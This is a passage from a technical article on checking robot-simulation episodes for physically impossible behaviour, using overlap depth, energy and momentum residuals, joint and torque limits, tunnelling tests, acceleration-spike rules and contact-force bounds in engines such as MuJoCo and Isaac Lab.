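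| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

Extra solver passes nearly doubled the exit speed here, although they normally make a simulation more accurate. The solver's target was to clear the whole overlap within one step, and the extra passes brought it closer to that target.

With RoboTwin's settings, the response also depends sharply on depth. The median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones, while MuJoCo showed no such jump. With those settings, a rise from 9 to 11 mm can therefore matter far more than one from 3 to 5 mm, at least for this can and basket.

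### How deep a legitimate impact goes

In an engine with soft contact, a body that lands hard sinks in before it stops, and nothing is wrong with the simulation. A simple model gives a first estimate of how far. Treat the contact as a spring with a damper, tuned so that the body returns to the surface as fast as possible without overshooting (critical damping). Let x be the depth, v the speed at impact and T the contact's time constant. Leaving gravity out, the motion obeys

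x″ + (2/T) x′ + x/T² = 0,

with x = 0 and x′ = v at the moment of impact. The solution is

x(t) = v t e^(−t/T).

The body stops sinking when x′ = v (1 − t/T) e^(−t/T) reaches zero, which happens at t = T. The peak depth is therefore

x_max = v T / e, where e ≈ 2.718.

Peak depth is proportional to impact speed and does not depend on the body's mass. The *MuJoCo Integration* page in the documentation for Newton, a physics engine that can use MuJoCo as its solver, gives MuJoCo's defaults as a time constant of 0.02 seconds and a damping ratio of 1 (critical damping). With these values, the peak depth is about 7 mm at 1 m/s and 22 mm at 3 m/s. A body reaches 3 m/s after falling 46 cm, so a robot that jumps off a low bench could legitimately sink into the floor by as much as the can's false overlap.

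MuJoCo's actual contact law also includes an impedance, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the contact resists and can vary with depth. *Rigid Collision Resolution*, which documents a similar solver in the Genesis engine, describes contacts with values near 1 as stiff. The simple model ignores this term and assumes a single contact point.

The stress test roughly shows how much these simplifications matter. For a body released from rest at depth d, the same equation predicts a top speed of d/(eT), which is 0.18 m/s from 10 mm and 0.37 m/s from 20 mm. When Zhou and colleagues pushed the can straight down into the basket floor in MuJoCo, it left the floor at 0.24 and 1.05 m/s. The prediction is fairly close at 10 mm but too low by a factor of almost three at 20 mm, perhaps because several pieces of the basket push at once. The model is accurate enough to show that a 2 mm limit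 would flag every jump. To set real limits, the engineer should drop the robot's own feet or gripper from several heights in the simulator and record the depths.

A shorter time constant makes impacts shallower. At 8 milliseconds, the shortest that MuJoCo accepts with a 4-millisecond step, the estimated depth at 3 m/s falls to 9 mm. But overlapping bodies also separate faster, and 42% of the cans were thrown at that setting. In an engine with hard contact, such as PhysX, the comparable estimate is the distance a body travels in one step, which is 12 mm at 3 m/s. The actual depth is usually less, because the engine starts generating contacts before the bodies meet.

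### One number for the whole episode

The greatest overlap depth in an episode works for detecting a brief spike, but it is poor at detecting a shallow overlap that lasts for seconds, such as a simulated finger that sinks 2 mm into a cup and holds it in a way no real finger could.

Summing depth multiplied by time, in millimetre-seconds, accounts for how long an overlap lasts. The finger scores 10 mm·s if it holds the cup for 5 seconds. The can's false overlap of 27.5 mm, which I take to last one step of 4 milliseconds, scores only 0.11. But a robot that stands still for 20 seconds with its feet 0.3 mm in the floor scores 6. Resting overlap is normal under soft contact, and its depth can change, since according to MuJoCo's documentation an object resting this way should rise a little when something pushes it sideways. Counting only the depth beyond an allowance, here 1 mm, keeps this normal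 overlap out of the score.

The table compares four cases. The landing uses the simple model with a 20-millisecond time constant. The last column gives the growth in depth that the motion does not explain.

| Case | Greatest depth | Depth beyond 1 mm × time | Unexplained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False contact, one step | 27.5 mm | 0.1 mm·s | over 26 mm |
| Landing at 3 m/s | 22 mm | 1.1 mm·s | none |
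| Finger 2 mm into a cup for 5 s | 2 mm | 5 mm·s | none |
| Standing for 20 s, feet 0.3 mm deep | 0.3 mm | 0 | none |

The greatest depth barely separates the false contact from the landing, and would not separate them if the false overlap were the median 21.5 mm. Comparing depth with motion separates them easily. In the first 4 milliseconds of the landing, the body moves at up to 3 m/s and sinks about 10 mm, less than the 12 mm its speed allows. Multiplying the depth beyond the allowance by time identifies the finger. All three measures are therefore worth storing.

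Measuring depth relative to size is useful when parts differ a lot in size. An overlap of 1 mm is trivial for a robot's foot, but it is twice the clearance of a peg that has only 0.5 mm, so the simulated peg could enter a hole in which a real one would jam. For assembly, the natural measure is depth divided by clearance, and for walls it is depth divided by thickness. Physics engine defaults can be far too loose by this standard. *Integration parameters*, a page in the Rapier engine's documentation, lists a default allowed error of 0.005, which is 5 mm if the scene uses metres, or ten times the peg's clearance.

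The check should record the maximum overlap at the start of an episode separately from the maximum afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO placed objects inside the floor or a table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushed the objects out at up to 1.83 m/s, and they came to rest before the policy acted. If the check kept a single maximum for the whole episode, a starting overlap of 37.7 mm would hide any smaller overlap that the policy caused later.

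## Checking energy and momentum

Even when no bodies overlap, a simulated robot can wrongly gain speed from integration error or from a force that the environment's code failed to switch off. In both cases energy or momentum appears without a source, so a check that tracks both can detect faults that its author did not anticipate.

### Why energy need not stay constant

A robot's mechanical energy is the sum of its kinetic energy, which comes from motion, and its potential energy, which comes from height and from stretched springs. Checking that this total stays constant is the wrong test for nearly every working robot. *Energy and Power*, a textbook chapter on simulating jointed bodies, illustrates this with a 59 kg model of a person jumping. The model's energy is constant while it falls freely. It also stays constant when the model bounces on a stiff spring between foot and ground, provided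 that the total includes the energy in the spring. Once the ground contact has damping, energy drops at the impact. When the knee applies a torque of 900 newton-metres for 0.2 seconds, energy rises and the model jumps. A check for constant energy would flag the damped landing and the jump, though both are legitimate.

The correct rule allows for these changes. According to OpenStax's *Nonconservative Forces*, mechanical energy changes by exactly the work of the nonconservative forces, such as friction or a person's push. For a robot, this means

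change in mechanical energy = actuator work + outside work − dissipation.

Dissipation is the energy that friction, damping and inelastic impacts turn into heat. It cannot be negative, because none of them can turn heat back into motion. Moving the two work terms to the left gives the energy residual:

energy residual = change in mechanical energy − actuator work − outside work = −dissipation.

In an exact simulation, the residual is therefore zero or negative. For example, a robot that drops half a metre and lands without bouncing has a large negative residual, but its motion is physically plausible. Only a positive residual is suspicious, because it means the robot gained energy that no motor or outside force supplied.

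Testing only for positive values also makes the check much easier to build, because it needs no friction model. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) turns a similar balance into a training penalty, so that a learned robot dynamics model does not create energy from nothing that the policy could exploit. That penalty applies to both positive and negative mismatches, so it needs an explicit model of friction in tasks like pushing and sliding.

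### Computing each term

Mechanical energy is a sum over all the bodies in the robot:

E = Σ (½mv² + ½ω·Iω + mgz) + spring energy.

For each body, m is the mass, v the speed of its centre of mass, ω its rate of rotation, I its inertia and z the height of its centre of mass. A spring of stiffness k stretched by x stores ½kx² of energy. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists sensors for kinetic and potential energy, named e_kinetic and e_potential. Pinocchio, a library for robot dynamics, can compute both outside the simulator, but its potential energy covers only gravity, so the engineer has to add the energy of any springs.

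Summing energy over bodies can miss the kinetic energy of the motor rotors, because simulators often add a rotor's inertia to the joint instead of modeling the rotor as a separate body. A joint with 0.01 kg·m² of rotor inertia holds 2 J at 20 radians per second. If the sum omits this energy, it seems to disappear when the joint speeds up and reappear when the joint slows down.

The actuator work is a sum over all joints and all physics steps:

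actuator work = Σ τ × ½(ω + ω′) × h.

Here τ is the torque that the motor applied during the step, ω and ω′ are the joint's speeds at the start and end of the step, and h is the length of the step. For a sliding joint, force and linear speed replace torque and angular speed. The torque has to be the value after the motor's limits are applied, since a policy may command 100 newton-metres from a motor that can give only 30. The work also has to keep its sign, because a motor that speeds a leg up with 10 J and then brakes it by the same amount has done no net work. Adding absolute values would give 20 J, and the check would then miss an unexplained energy gain of up to 20 J.

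Averaging the two speeds may look like a refinement, but the check depends on it. Take a joint with inertia I and no load except the motor. During one step its speed rises from ω to ω′ = ω + τh/I, so its kinetic energy changes by

½I(ω′² − ω²) = τh × ½(ω + ω′),

which is exactly the work computed with the average speed. Using the starting speed alone leaves an error of τ²h²/(2I) per step. For a torque of 20 newton-metres, an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and a step of 4 milliseconds, the error is 0.032 J per step, or 8 W. It is positive whether the motor accelerates the joint or brakes it, so twelve such joints would appear to create nearly 100 W. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, reach the same conclusion for the power balance of a damped robot. With power sampled at the start of a step, the error per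 step shrinks with the square of the step length. With the average of both ends, it shrinks with the cube.

Sampling at the wrong instant has a similar effect. Since MuJoCo's energy and force values lag one step behind the new state, the log after call number k holds the energy and torque from the start of step k but the joint speeds from its end. The residual for step k needs these values:

- the energy logged after call k + 1, minus the energy logged after call k
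- the torque logged after call k
- the average of the joint speeds logged after calls k − 1 and k

MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator evaluates the forces several times per step, so some logged values can come from an intermediate stage. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found this for body positions in Reacher, a standard benchmark, although the discrepancy was only a few billionths. Computing the energy afterwards from saved positions and speeds avoids the problem.

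### Gains that a total hides

The residual for a whole episode can be negative even if the robot gained energy from a simulator error. Suppose a 30 kg robot lands at 3 m/s and loses 135 J, then gains 20 J from such an error. The total is −115 J, so the episode passes. The program should instead keep the running sum of the residual, its lowest value so far, and the largest rise above that low point, which is 20 J in this example.

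Dissipation can also mask a simultaneous energy gain. If the joints lose 50 W to damping while an error supplies 20 W, the residual still shows a net loss of 30 W. Each joint's damping loss is its damping coefficient times the square of its speed, so adding these losses back to the residual reveals the 20 W gain. Losses from friction and impacts at contacts are harder to separate out, and the best approach is to compute the energy balance at each contact.

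### The energy of the ejected can

The can that shot out of its basket weighed 10 g. Its kinetic energy was

½ × 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0002 J before the ejection, and
½ × 0.01 × 22² = 2.42 J one step later.

No part of the robot touched the can, so the actuators did no work on it. If the can had dropped 10 cm, gravity would have supplied 0.01 × 9.81 × 0.1, or about 0.01 J. A basket at rest could have returned at most the 0.0002 J that the can already had. The residual is therefore 2.4 J, as Zhou and colleagues also report, which is almost 250 times the energy from such a drop. The solver added this energy when it corrected for an overlap that did not exist.

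The numerical error in a scene with two heavy robot arms could easily hide a gain of 2.4 J. The check should therefore compute a residual for each loose object as well as for the robot. Dividing an object's residual by its weight, mg, gives a height that can be compared across objects of different mass. In Zhou and colleagues' stress test, a 10 g can left the basket at 8.77 m/s with 0.38 J of kinetic energy, and a 100 g can left at 6.86 m/s with 2.35 J. A limit of 1 J would flag only the heavier can, but the gains correspond to heights of 3.9 and 2.4 metres, both far too large for a can at rest in a basket.

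An object that the robot is handling gains energy legitimately, because the hand does work on it. Computing the work at the contact itself separates this from a free gain:

contact work = Σ impulse · ½(u + u′),

where u and u′ are the velocities of one surface relative to the other, at the contact point, before and after each step. When a hand carries a cup without slipping, the relative velocity is zero, so the contact work is zero however fast the hand moves. Sliding friction makes it negative. In a bounce, it is negative while the bodies approach and positive while they separate, but the sum over the whole contact cannot exceed zero, because a real surface returns at most what it absorbed. The can's contact gave it an impulse of 0.218 newton-seconds at an average speed of 11.1 m/s, which comes to 2.4 J from a contact that had absorbed almost nothing. The recorder has to save the contact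 points for this test, as well as the impulses.

Some engines fail such a test even when no policy is acting. *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (2023) compared several engines on colliding bodies. In the game engine Unity, the energy rose continually until the body visibly bounced higher. The Havok engine also gained some energy but then settled into a low-energy state. The survey suggests that the extra energy comes from using the same impulse to correct a position error and apply a bounce. Dropping a few passive objects in the simulator before training shows how much energy its collisions add.

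### How much energy the integrator adds or removes

Even an ordinary free fall has a residual, because the simulator moves bodies in finite steps. MuJoCo's usual method, semi-implicit Euler, updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the position. For a body with upward speed v and height z, one step of length h gives

v′ = v − gh and z′ = z + hv′.

The two kinds of energy change by

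kinetic: ½m(v′² − v²) = −mghv + ½mg²h²
potential: mghv′ = mghv − mg²h²

and their sum is

−½mg²h².

The speed has cancelled out, so the body loses the same energy on every step, whether it is rising or falling. With 1/h steps per second, the loss is ½mg²h watts. A 30 kg robot with a 5-millisecond step loses 30 × 9.81² × 0.005 / 2 = 7.2 W, or 4.3 J over a 0.6-second jump.

A loss cannot cause a false alarm by itself, but the same error changes sign when the robot accelerates upwards. For a vertical acceleration a, repeating the calculation gives an error of ½mgah² per step, and free fall is the case a = −g. A robot that pushes off with an upward acceleration of 2g therefore appears to gain 14 W from nothing. Over a whole jump, from standing to standing, these gains and losses cancel, but a check that looks for the largest rise will find the push-off. A reasonable starting tolerance for a stretch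 of T seconds is

tolerance = c × ½mg²hT,

where c is a safety factor of perhaps 2 or 3 to cover strong push-offs. A fixed limit in joules would be too strict for a heavier robot or a longer step, and too loose for a light object.

Other integrators make different errors. In free fall, explicit Euler, which moves the body at its old speed, adds ½mg²h² of energy per step. Methods that average the old and new speeds are exact in free fall, as is the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4). Vibration is harder to simulate. For an undamped spring oscillating at ω radians per second, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)² at every step. At 5 oscillations per second and a 5-millisecond step, the energy grows by 2.5% per step and reaches about 130 times its starting value after one second.

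Integration errors accumulate over long runs. *Interactive Physically-Based Simulation of Roadheader Robot* (2022) found strong drift with explicit Euler and the explicit midpoint method. RK4 did well in short runs but poorly in long ones, while semi-implicit Euler stayed within a small range. *A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (2016) found that a passive chain of links lost energy under semi-implicit Euler at 1-millisecond steps, but not under a variational integrator, which derives its update from a physical principle that protects energy and momentum. The two results for semi-implicit Euler seem to conflict, but both are probably right. The method keeps energy bounded in simple systems such as a mass on a spring. In a chain, the inertia at each joint depends on the pose of the other links, and the standard update no longer guarantees this bound.

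The step length can matter more than the choice of method. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured RK4's relative energy drift on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum commonly used to test reinforcement learning. The drift was 0.36% at the benchmark's step of 0.2 seconds and about 850 times smaller at 0.05 seconds.

An engineer can measure a particular simulator's energy error in a swing test with motors and damping switched off. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark that covers Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, measures a pendulum's energy at the peaks of its swing, where kinetic energy is zero and height alone determines the total.

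If the robot still gains energy, the cause may be the integrator or the contacts. The *Simulation Stability Checklist* in the documentation for DART, another physics engine, lists both as causes of slow drift. Rerunning the episode with half the time step helps distinguish integration error from a real outside source of energy, because the free-fall error halves while the energy from a forgotten force stays roughly the same. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a broader version of this test, replaying a sample of successful trajectories with smaller steps or tighter tolerances and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds.

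### Legitimate causes of a positive residual

Soft contact stores energy during a landing and returns part of it. If a 30 kg robot lands at 3 m/s and sinks 22 mm into the floor, rising back to the surface takes 30 × 9.81 × 0.022 = 6.5 J, which the contact supplies. A check that counts only kinetic and gravitational energy therefore shows a 6.5 J gain just after the landing. The contact-work sum handles this correctly because the contact absorbed far more than 6.5 J as the robot sank. Springs in the legs cause the same false gain if their energy is left out of the potential energy.

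A moving platform does work on whatever stands on it. A lift that raises the 30 kg robot at 0.5 m/s supplies 147 W, and a treadmill can supply power through friction. The outside work must therefore include the contact force on the robot times the platform's velocity, integrated over time. In MuJoCo, the platform may be a mocap body, which the user's program moves directly. The log contains no actuator torque for it, so its work is easy to overlook.

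Training programs often push a robot at random to teach it to recover. If the push is a force, its work is the force times the average velocity of the point where it acts, times the length of the time step. Some programs instead add the push directly to the robot's velocity, so the energy it supplies depends on how fast the robot was moving. Adding 1 m/s to a 30 kg robot supplies 15 J if the robot is at rest, but 45 J if it is already moving at 1 m/s in that direction.

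Environment code can also add energy when it writes positions into the simulation between steps. The simplest remedy is to compute the energy just before and after each write and count the difference as outside work. The log should list these entries separately from pushes. If a policy can trigger a write that throws the robot forward, the added energy won't appear in the residual, because it has been counted as outside work, and only the list of writes will show where it came from.

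### Tests for a robot in flight

When a robot is touching nothing, its motion can be checked in two ways without torque data. Its motors and joints exert equal and opposite forces and torques on the parts they connect, so they cannot change the motion of its centre of mass or its total angular momentum about that point. If the simulation has no air resistance, the centre of mass must accelerate straight down at g, and the angular momentum about it must stay constant.

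The first test compares the velocity of the centre of mass at time t after take-off with its velocity at take-off minus gt in the vertical direction. Velocity is a better choice than position here. Semi-implicit Euler gives a falling body exactly the right velocity but places it ½ght too low, which comes to 1.5 cm after 0.6 seconds with a 5-millisecond step. The second test uses

L = Σ [Iω + m(p − c) × (v − w)],

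where p and v are the position and velocity of each body's centre, and c and w are those of the whole robot's centre of mass. MuJoCo has sensors for both quantities, subtreelinvel and subtreeangmom.

A backflip passes both tests. For example, a 30 kg robot leaves the ground at 3 m/s and stays in the air for 0.61 seconds. With its legs extended, it has an inertia of 1.2 kg·m² about the axis of the flip and turns at 6 radians per second, so its angular momentum is 7.2 kg·m²/s. Pulling the legs in halves the inertia and doubles the turning rate to 12 radians per second. If the robot stays tucked for 0.41 seconds, it turns about 350 degrees over the whole flight. Its angular momentum stays at 7.2 kg·m²/s, and its centre of mass follows an ordinary free fall. The rotational energy, L²/(2I), rises from 21.6 to 43.2 J in mid-air, so a check for constant energy would flag the flip, but the power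 balance would not, because it includes the 21.6 J of work the leg motors did to pull the legs in.

The table compares the backflip with three flights in which a phantom force acts on the robot, all after 0.6 seconds. In these three, the robot takes off straight up at 3 m/s with no spin and keeps its legs extended. The force of 30 newtons is about a tenth of the robot's weight.

| Flight | Velocity error | Change in angular momentum | Energy residual |
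|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 N upwards through the centre of mass | 0.6 m/s | 0 | 15 J at the top, 0 at landing |
| 30 N sideways, 20 cm above the centre of mass | 0.6 m/s | 3.6 kg·m²/s | 11 J |
| Twist of 6 newton-metres | 0 | 3.6 kg·m²/s | 5 J |

The residuals exclude the integrator's loss of about 4 J, which would nearly hide the last residual. The momentum tests are much more sensitive. A change of 3.6 kg·m²/s is half the angular momentum of a complete backflip, so a robot that can gain that much in mid-air has little need to jump well.

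Such a force is likely to come from a push that the program failed to clear. In MuJoCo, an outside force that the program writes into the input fields stays there until the program changes it, so a push meant to last 0.1 seconds can act for the rest of the episode. DART, by contrast, clears forces after each step by default. A check that subtracts every logged outside force would miss this error, because the log includes the leftover push. The check should subtract only the pushes specified in the training schedule.

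The program also has to decide when the robot is in flight. Measuring the gap between the robot's meshes and everything around it is safer than relying on the engine's contact list or contact forces. The engine may have dropped a contact from the list, and requiring zero contact force would exclude the steps in which a false contact pushes the robot. Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dojo* that MuJoCo's soft contact model can produce forces between bodies that are not yet touching. A step should therefore count as flight only if the gap exceeds the distance at which the engine starts to generate contact forces.

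Some error remains even in a clean flight. Howell and colleagues simulated a free-floating humanoid with no gravity, contacts, damping or joint limits, and drove its joints with random inputs for one second. In MuJoCo, momentum and energy drifted at every time step they tried, from 1 to 100 milliseconds. Their own engine, Dojo, which uses a variational integrator, kept momentum constant to within rounding error. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing engine, but anyone can repeat it with their own robot in a few minutes and use the measured drift as the tolerance for both flight tests.

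The centre-of-mass test also works for a robot on the ground if the log includes contact forces. The robot's mass times the acceleration of its centre of mass must equal the sum of its weight, the contact forces and any other outside forces. The box-surfing seekers from the hide-and-seek experiment would fail this test because they sped up forwards while friction, the only horizontal outside force, pointed backwards.

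## Checking speeds, joint limits, contact forces and constraints

An energy check cannot detect a simulated motor that is faster or stronger than the real one, because the energy balance counts its work as ordinary actuator work. Catching this requires checking the episode against the real hardware's limits on joint speed, position and torque.

### Limits from the data sheet

At every physics step, the check divides each joint's speed and torque by the maximum values in the motor's data sheet and keeps the largest ratio. A joint that turns at 25 radians per second scores 2.5 if the real motor can reach only 10. Ratios make a large hip joint comparable with a small finger joint, so one threshold can cover the whole robot. The check also measures how far each joint's angle lies outside its range.

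Separate limits on speed and torque accept some combinations that no motor can deliver. In a simple electric motor at a fixed voltage, the available torque falls in a straight line as the speed rises:

available torque = maximum torque × (1 − speed / top speed).

A motor with a maximum torque of 30 newton-metres and a top speed of 10 radians per second can give only 6 newton-metres at 8 radians per second. A simulated joint that applies 30 newton-metres at that speed passes separate checks on torque and speed, but it delivers 240 W, five times what the real motor could at that speed. If the data sheet includes a torque-speed curve, the check should use it.

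Joint limits also put a ceiling on the speed of the hand. A joint that turns at ω moves a point at distance r from its axis at speed ωr, and the hand can't move faster than the sum of these speeds over all the joints. Take an arm whose three joints reach 5 radians per second and lie at most 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 m from the hand:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 8 m/s.

The real maximum is usually lower, because the arm reaches this speed only when it is fully stretched and every joint turns the same way at top speed. For a walking robot, the check must also add the speed of the trunk. The hand's maximum speed also limits how fast it can knock other objects away. A light object at rest that bounces off a much heavier hand leaves at no more than twice the hand's speed, which is 16 m/s here. Even a direct hit from this arm could not have sent the can out of its basket at 22 m/s.

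### Isaac Lab's termination functions

Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, already includes several hardware tests. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* defines them as termination functions, which end an episode when a condition holds. Besides two functions that deal with time limits and changes of command, the module contains these:

| Function | Ends the episode when |
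|---|---|
| joint_pos_out_of_limit | a joint is outside its soft position limits |
| joint_pos_out_of_manual_limit | a joint is outside a range that the user sets |
| joint_vel_out_of_limit | a joint exceeds its soft speed limit |
| joint_vel_out_of_manual_limit | a joint exceeds a speed that the user sets |
| joint_effort_out_of_limit | the torque a joint applied differs from the torque its controller computed |
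| illegal_contact | the contact force on a chosen body exceeds a threshold |
| root_height_below_minimum | the robot's base is too low (flat ground only) |
| bad_orientation | the robot tilts too far |

The soft limits normally lie somewhat inside the hard ones, so a joint can exceed a soft limit without doing anything impossible.

Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* lists an August 2025 correction to the logic of the torque function, which detects clipping. If the controller computes more torque than the motor can supply, the actuator model applies only the maximum, and the function ends the episode because the computed and applied torques differ. The motion is still physically plausible, since the joint received only what the motor could supply. Early in training, a policy may hit this limit constantly. For a plausibility check, it makes more sense to count the clipped steps and let the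 episode continue.

The module has no general check for abnormal robot states, such as invalid numbers, deep overlap or a gain in energy. A NaN joint speed passes the speed tests. The torque function happens to catch a NaN torque, because PyTorch's closeness test treats NaN as different from every value, including another NaN. An engineer can write a function in a few lines that ends the episode if any position or speed is invalid, or if any joint exceeds, say, twice its speed limit.

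The contact function takes the largest force in the sensor's recent history, but the joint functions read only the current value. A joint that exceeds its limit for one physics step and recovers before the next evaluation therefore passes. Running the same comparisons after every physics step catches these brief violations.

### When the engine limits the speed itself

A speed check can find no violations simply because the physics engine caps joint speeds at or below the check's threshold. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* recommends such a cap early in training, when high joint speeds often make the simulation unstable, and suggests 200 to 300 degrees per second (about 3.5 to 5.2 radians per second). If the cap is 5 radians per second, a check for speeds above 5 will normally find nothing, whatever the policy does.

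The clamp can still help the policy in a way that no real part would. Suppose a motor applies 20 newton-metres of torque to a joint that the engine holds at 5 radians per second. The motor supplies 100 W, but the engine removes all of it, like a perfect brake, so the joint doesn't speed up. The energy residual is negative, so the episode passes the energy check too. A policy trained this way can apply full torque without learning to slow down.

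The check should count the physics steps that each joint spends within, say, 1% of the speed clamp. A joint that reaches the clamp for 20 steps out of 5,000 is probably just making a fast movement, but if it stays there for 1,500 steps, its motion depends on the clamp. The same count works for torque, and NVIDIA recommends taking the torque cap from the actuator's specification.

A clamp may be active in some software versions and not in others. Isaac Lab's *Release Notes* describe an update that restored the pre-2.0 behaviour of speed limits for implicit actuators, whose control law the physics engine computes. They also list new settings, velocity_limit_sim and effort_limit_sim. A quick test is to drive an unloaded joint at full torque and see where its speed levels off.

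A joint's speed can sometimes exceed the clamp. The PhysX solver handles constraints in a fixed order, with later ones taking priority, and NVIDIA describes an option that moves the speed limit to the end. Without that option, a contact can push a joint past the clamp after the solver has applied the limit. A speed above the clamp is then a sign that another constraint drove the joint, so the ordinary speed check is worth keeping alongside the count.

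### Passing through a wall between steps

Tunnelling occurs when a body passes through a wall between two physics steps, so the simulator never detects contact. At 1 m/s and a step of 2 milliseconds, a body moves 2 mm per step, which is enough for a sharp tip to skip a 2 mm wall. Thicker bodies must move faster to tunnel. A fingertip 15 mm thick has to move 17 mm in one step to cross the same wall without overlapping it at either step. But moving about half that distance already puts most of the fingertip beyond the wall, and the solver may then push it out on the far side.

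The ceiling on hand speed shows which walls are at risk. A hand at 8 m/s covers 16 mm in 2 milliseconds, so some part of it could skip any wall thinner than that. During the episode, the check computes

speed towards the wall × length of the step / thickness of the wall

and records the steps in which this ratio reaches 1. Only the component of velocity perpendicular to the wall counts, since a hand that slides quickly along a wall is in no danger of crossing it.

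A high ratio shows only that tunnelling was possible. To find out whether it happened, the check can use the line-crossing test for thin parts, which for a flat wall reduces to comparing the side that the body is on before and after the step. Let n be a unit vector perpendicular to the wall, p₀ a point on its middle plane, and p the body's position. The signed distance

s = n · (p − p₀)

is positive on one side and negative on the other. If it changes from s to s′ in one step, the body crossed the plane after a fraction s / (s − s′) of the step. For example, a tip that goes from +1.8 mm to −1.2 mm crosses after 60% of the step. The check then computes the position at that moment and tests whether it lies on the wall or in an opening such as a doorway.

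This test also catches slow crossings, because the sign changes no matter how many steps the crossing takes. For a closed arena, an even simpler test is whether every object is still inside.

### Sudden changes in acceleration

A spike in acceleration may reveal a violation that nobody has written a specific check for. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used a spike rule to clean simulation records. They generated random MuJoCo scenes with blocks, pulleys and slopes, and turned the results into physics questions for training language models. Some scenes contained events that the questions did not account for, such as a block hitting a pulley or falling off a plane, so the records had to stop before those events.

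Their rule slides a window along a body's recorded acceleration a. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the samples in the window, and cuts the record at the start of the window if

max |aᵢ − μ| ≥ kσ, with k = 5.

The rule needs no knowledge of the scene, but it has a blind spot, because a spike also raises the standard deviation it is measured against. Suppose one of n samples lies at distance d from the mean. The other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1), which happens when they are all equal. Therefore

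nσ² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1), which gives |d| ≤ σ√(n − 1).

No sample can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, however large the spike. With k = 5, the rule can't flag a spike in a window of fewer than 26 samples. If the software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, as some packages do by default, the minimum window is 27 samples.

The flying can's speed rose by 21.8 m/s in 4 milliseconds, an acceleration of 5,450 m/s². In a window of 11 samples where the other ten are 9.8 m/s², the mean is 504 m/s² and the standard deviation is 1,564 m/s². The spike is therefore 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule does not flag it. A window of 26 samples covers about a tenth of a second at this step length, but more than half a second in a log with 50 entries per second.

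Longer spikes need longer windows. If m of the n samples in a window share the same high value and the rest are equal, the high samples are √((n − m)/m) standard deviations from the mean, so a spike that lasts four steps needs a window of at least 104 samples to reach five standard deviations. The rule can also miss vibration completely, because when acceleration alternates between two values, every sample is one standard deviation from the mean. It would therefore miss the twitching of Sims's swimmers.

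The rule can also raise a false alarm when every sample in the window is identical, as in an ideal free fall, because both sides of the inequality are then zero and "≥" is satisfied. Adding a minimum value for σ fixes this. Replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from that median, lets the rule catch most of the spikes it would otherwise miss, because one spike barely changes a median.

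For robots, a fixed threshold on the change in velocity is probably a better starting point. Zhou and colleagues select an object as a candidate if it touched another body within the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s within one 4-millisecond step, which is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Before they compare it with free fall, the object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 milliseconds and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or stay in violent contact with its container. These conditions are necessary because a normal landing also changes velocity abruptly.

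### Contact forces

A limit on peak contact force depends on the length of the physics step. The can received an impulse of 0.218 newton-seconds in a 4-millisecond step, which is an average force of 54.5 newtons, or about 556 times its weight. The same impulse in a 2-millisecond step would give 109 newtons. A 30 kg robot landing at 3 m/s needs an impulse of 90 newton-seconds to stop, ignoring gravity. In an engine with hard contact, that could appear as 22,500 newtons over a single 4-millisecond step, while a real landing spread over 50 milliseconds averages 1,800 newtons.

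The total impulse of an impact is a better measure because it hardly depends on the step. For an object that hits a fixed surface, it should be at most

2 × mass × speed of approach,

apart from the small impulse needed to support the object's weight. The can was moving at 0.2 m/s, so its limit was 0.004 newton-seconds, and the actual impulse was more than 50 times that.

The vector sum of the contact forces on a held object and its weight must also equal the object's mass times its acceleration. For *DexCanvas*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human hand to reproduce motion-capture data and recorded the contact forces. In their example grasp, the thumb and index finger press with nearly the same force throughout, as they must to keep the object from accelerating sideways.

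Their overall test is much weaker. They call an episode physically valid if the object stays within 5 cm of its recorded path. This shows that the simulated hand can produce the motion, but it doesn't test whether the forces are within a real hand's limits or whether friction could have held the object. A dataset labeled "physically valid" may therefore still need the hardware and friction checks.

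Forces that keep growing while the robot lies still are another warning sign. In *Humanoid hand explodes on collision*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a robot that fell on its left hand. The fingers began to jerk, and the forces rose until Isaac Sim crashed, even though the user had set the joint limits correctly. Reducing the finger joints' stiffness from 1,000 to 1.7 and their damping from 500 to 0.1 delayed the failure.

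An engineer can look for this problem before training. NVIDIA advises against a product of joint frequency and step length much greater than 1, where

joint frequency = √(stiffness / inertia).

Suppose a finger segment weighs 20 g and is 5 cm long, so its inertia is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m². With a 4-millisecond step and stiffness in newton-metres per radian, the product is about 31 at the user's original setting and 1.3 at the reduced one.

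### Constraint residuals

A constraint residual is the amount by which a simulated state breaks a rule that the solver is supposed to enforce. For a joint limit, it is how far the joint angle lies outside the permitted range. Multiplying that angle, in radians, by the distance from the joint to the hand gives how far the error moves the hand. If the hand is 0.8 m from the joint, an error of 0.05 radians moves it by 4 cm.

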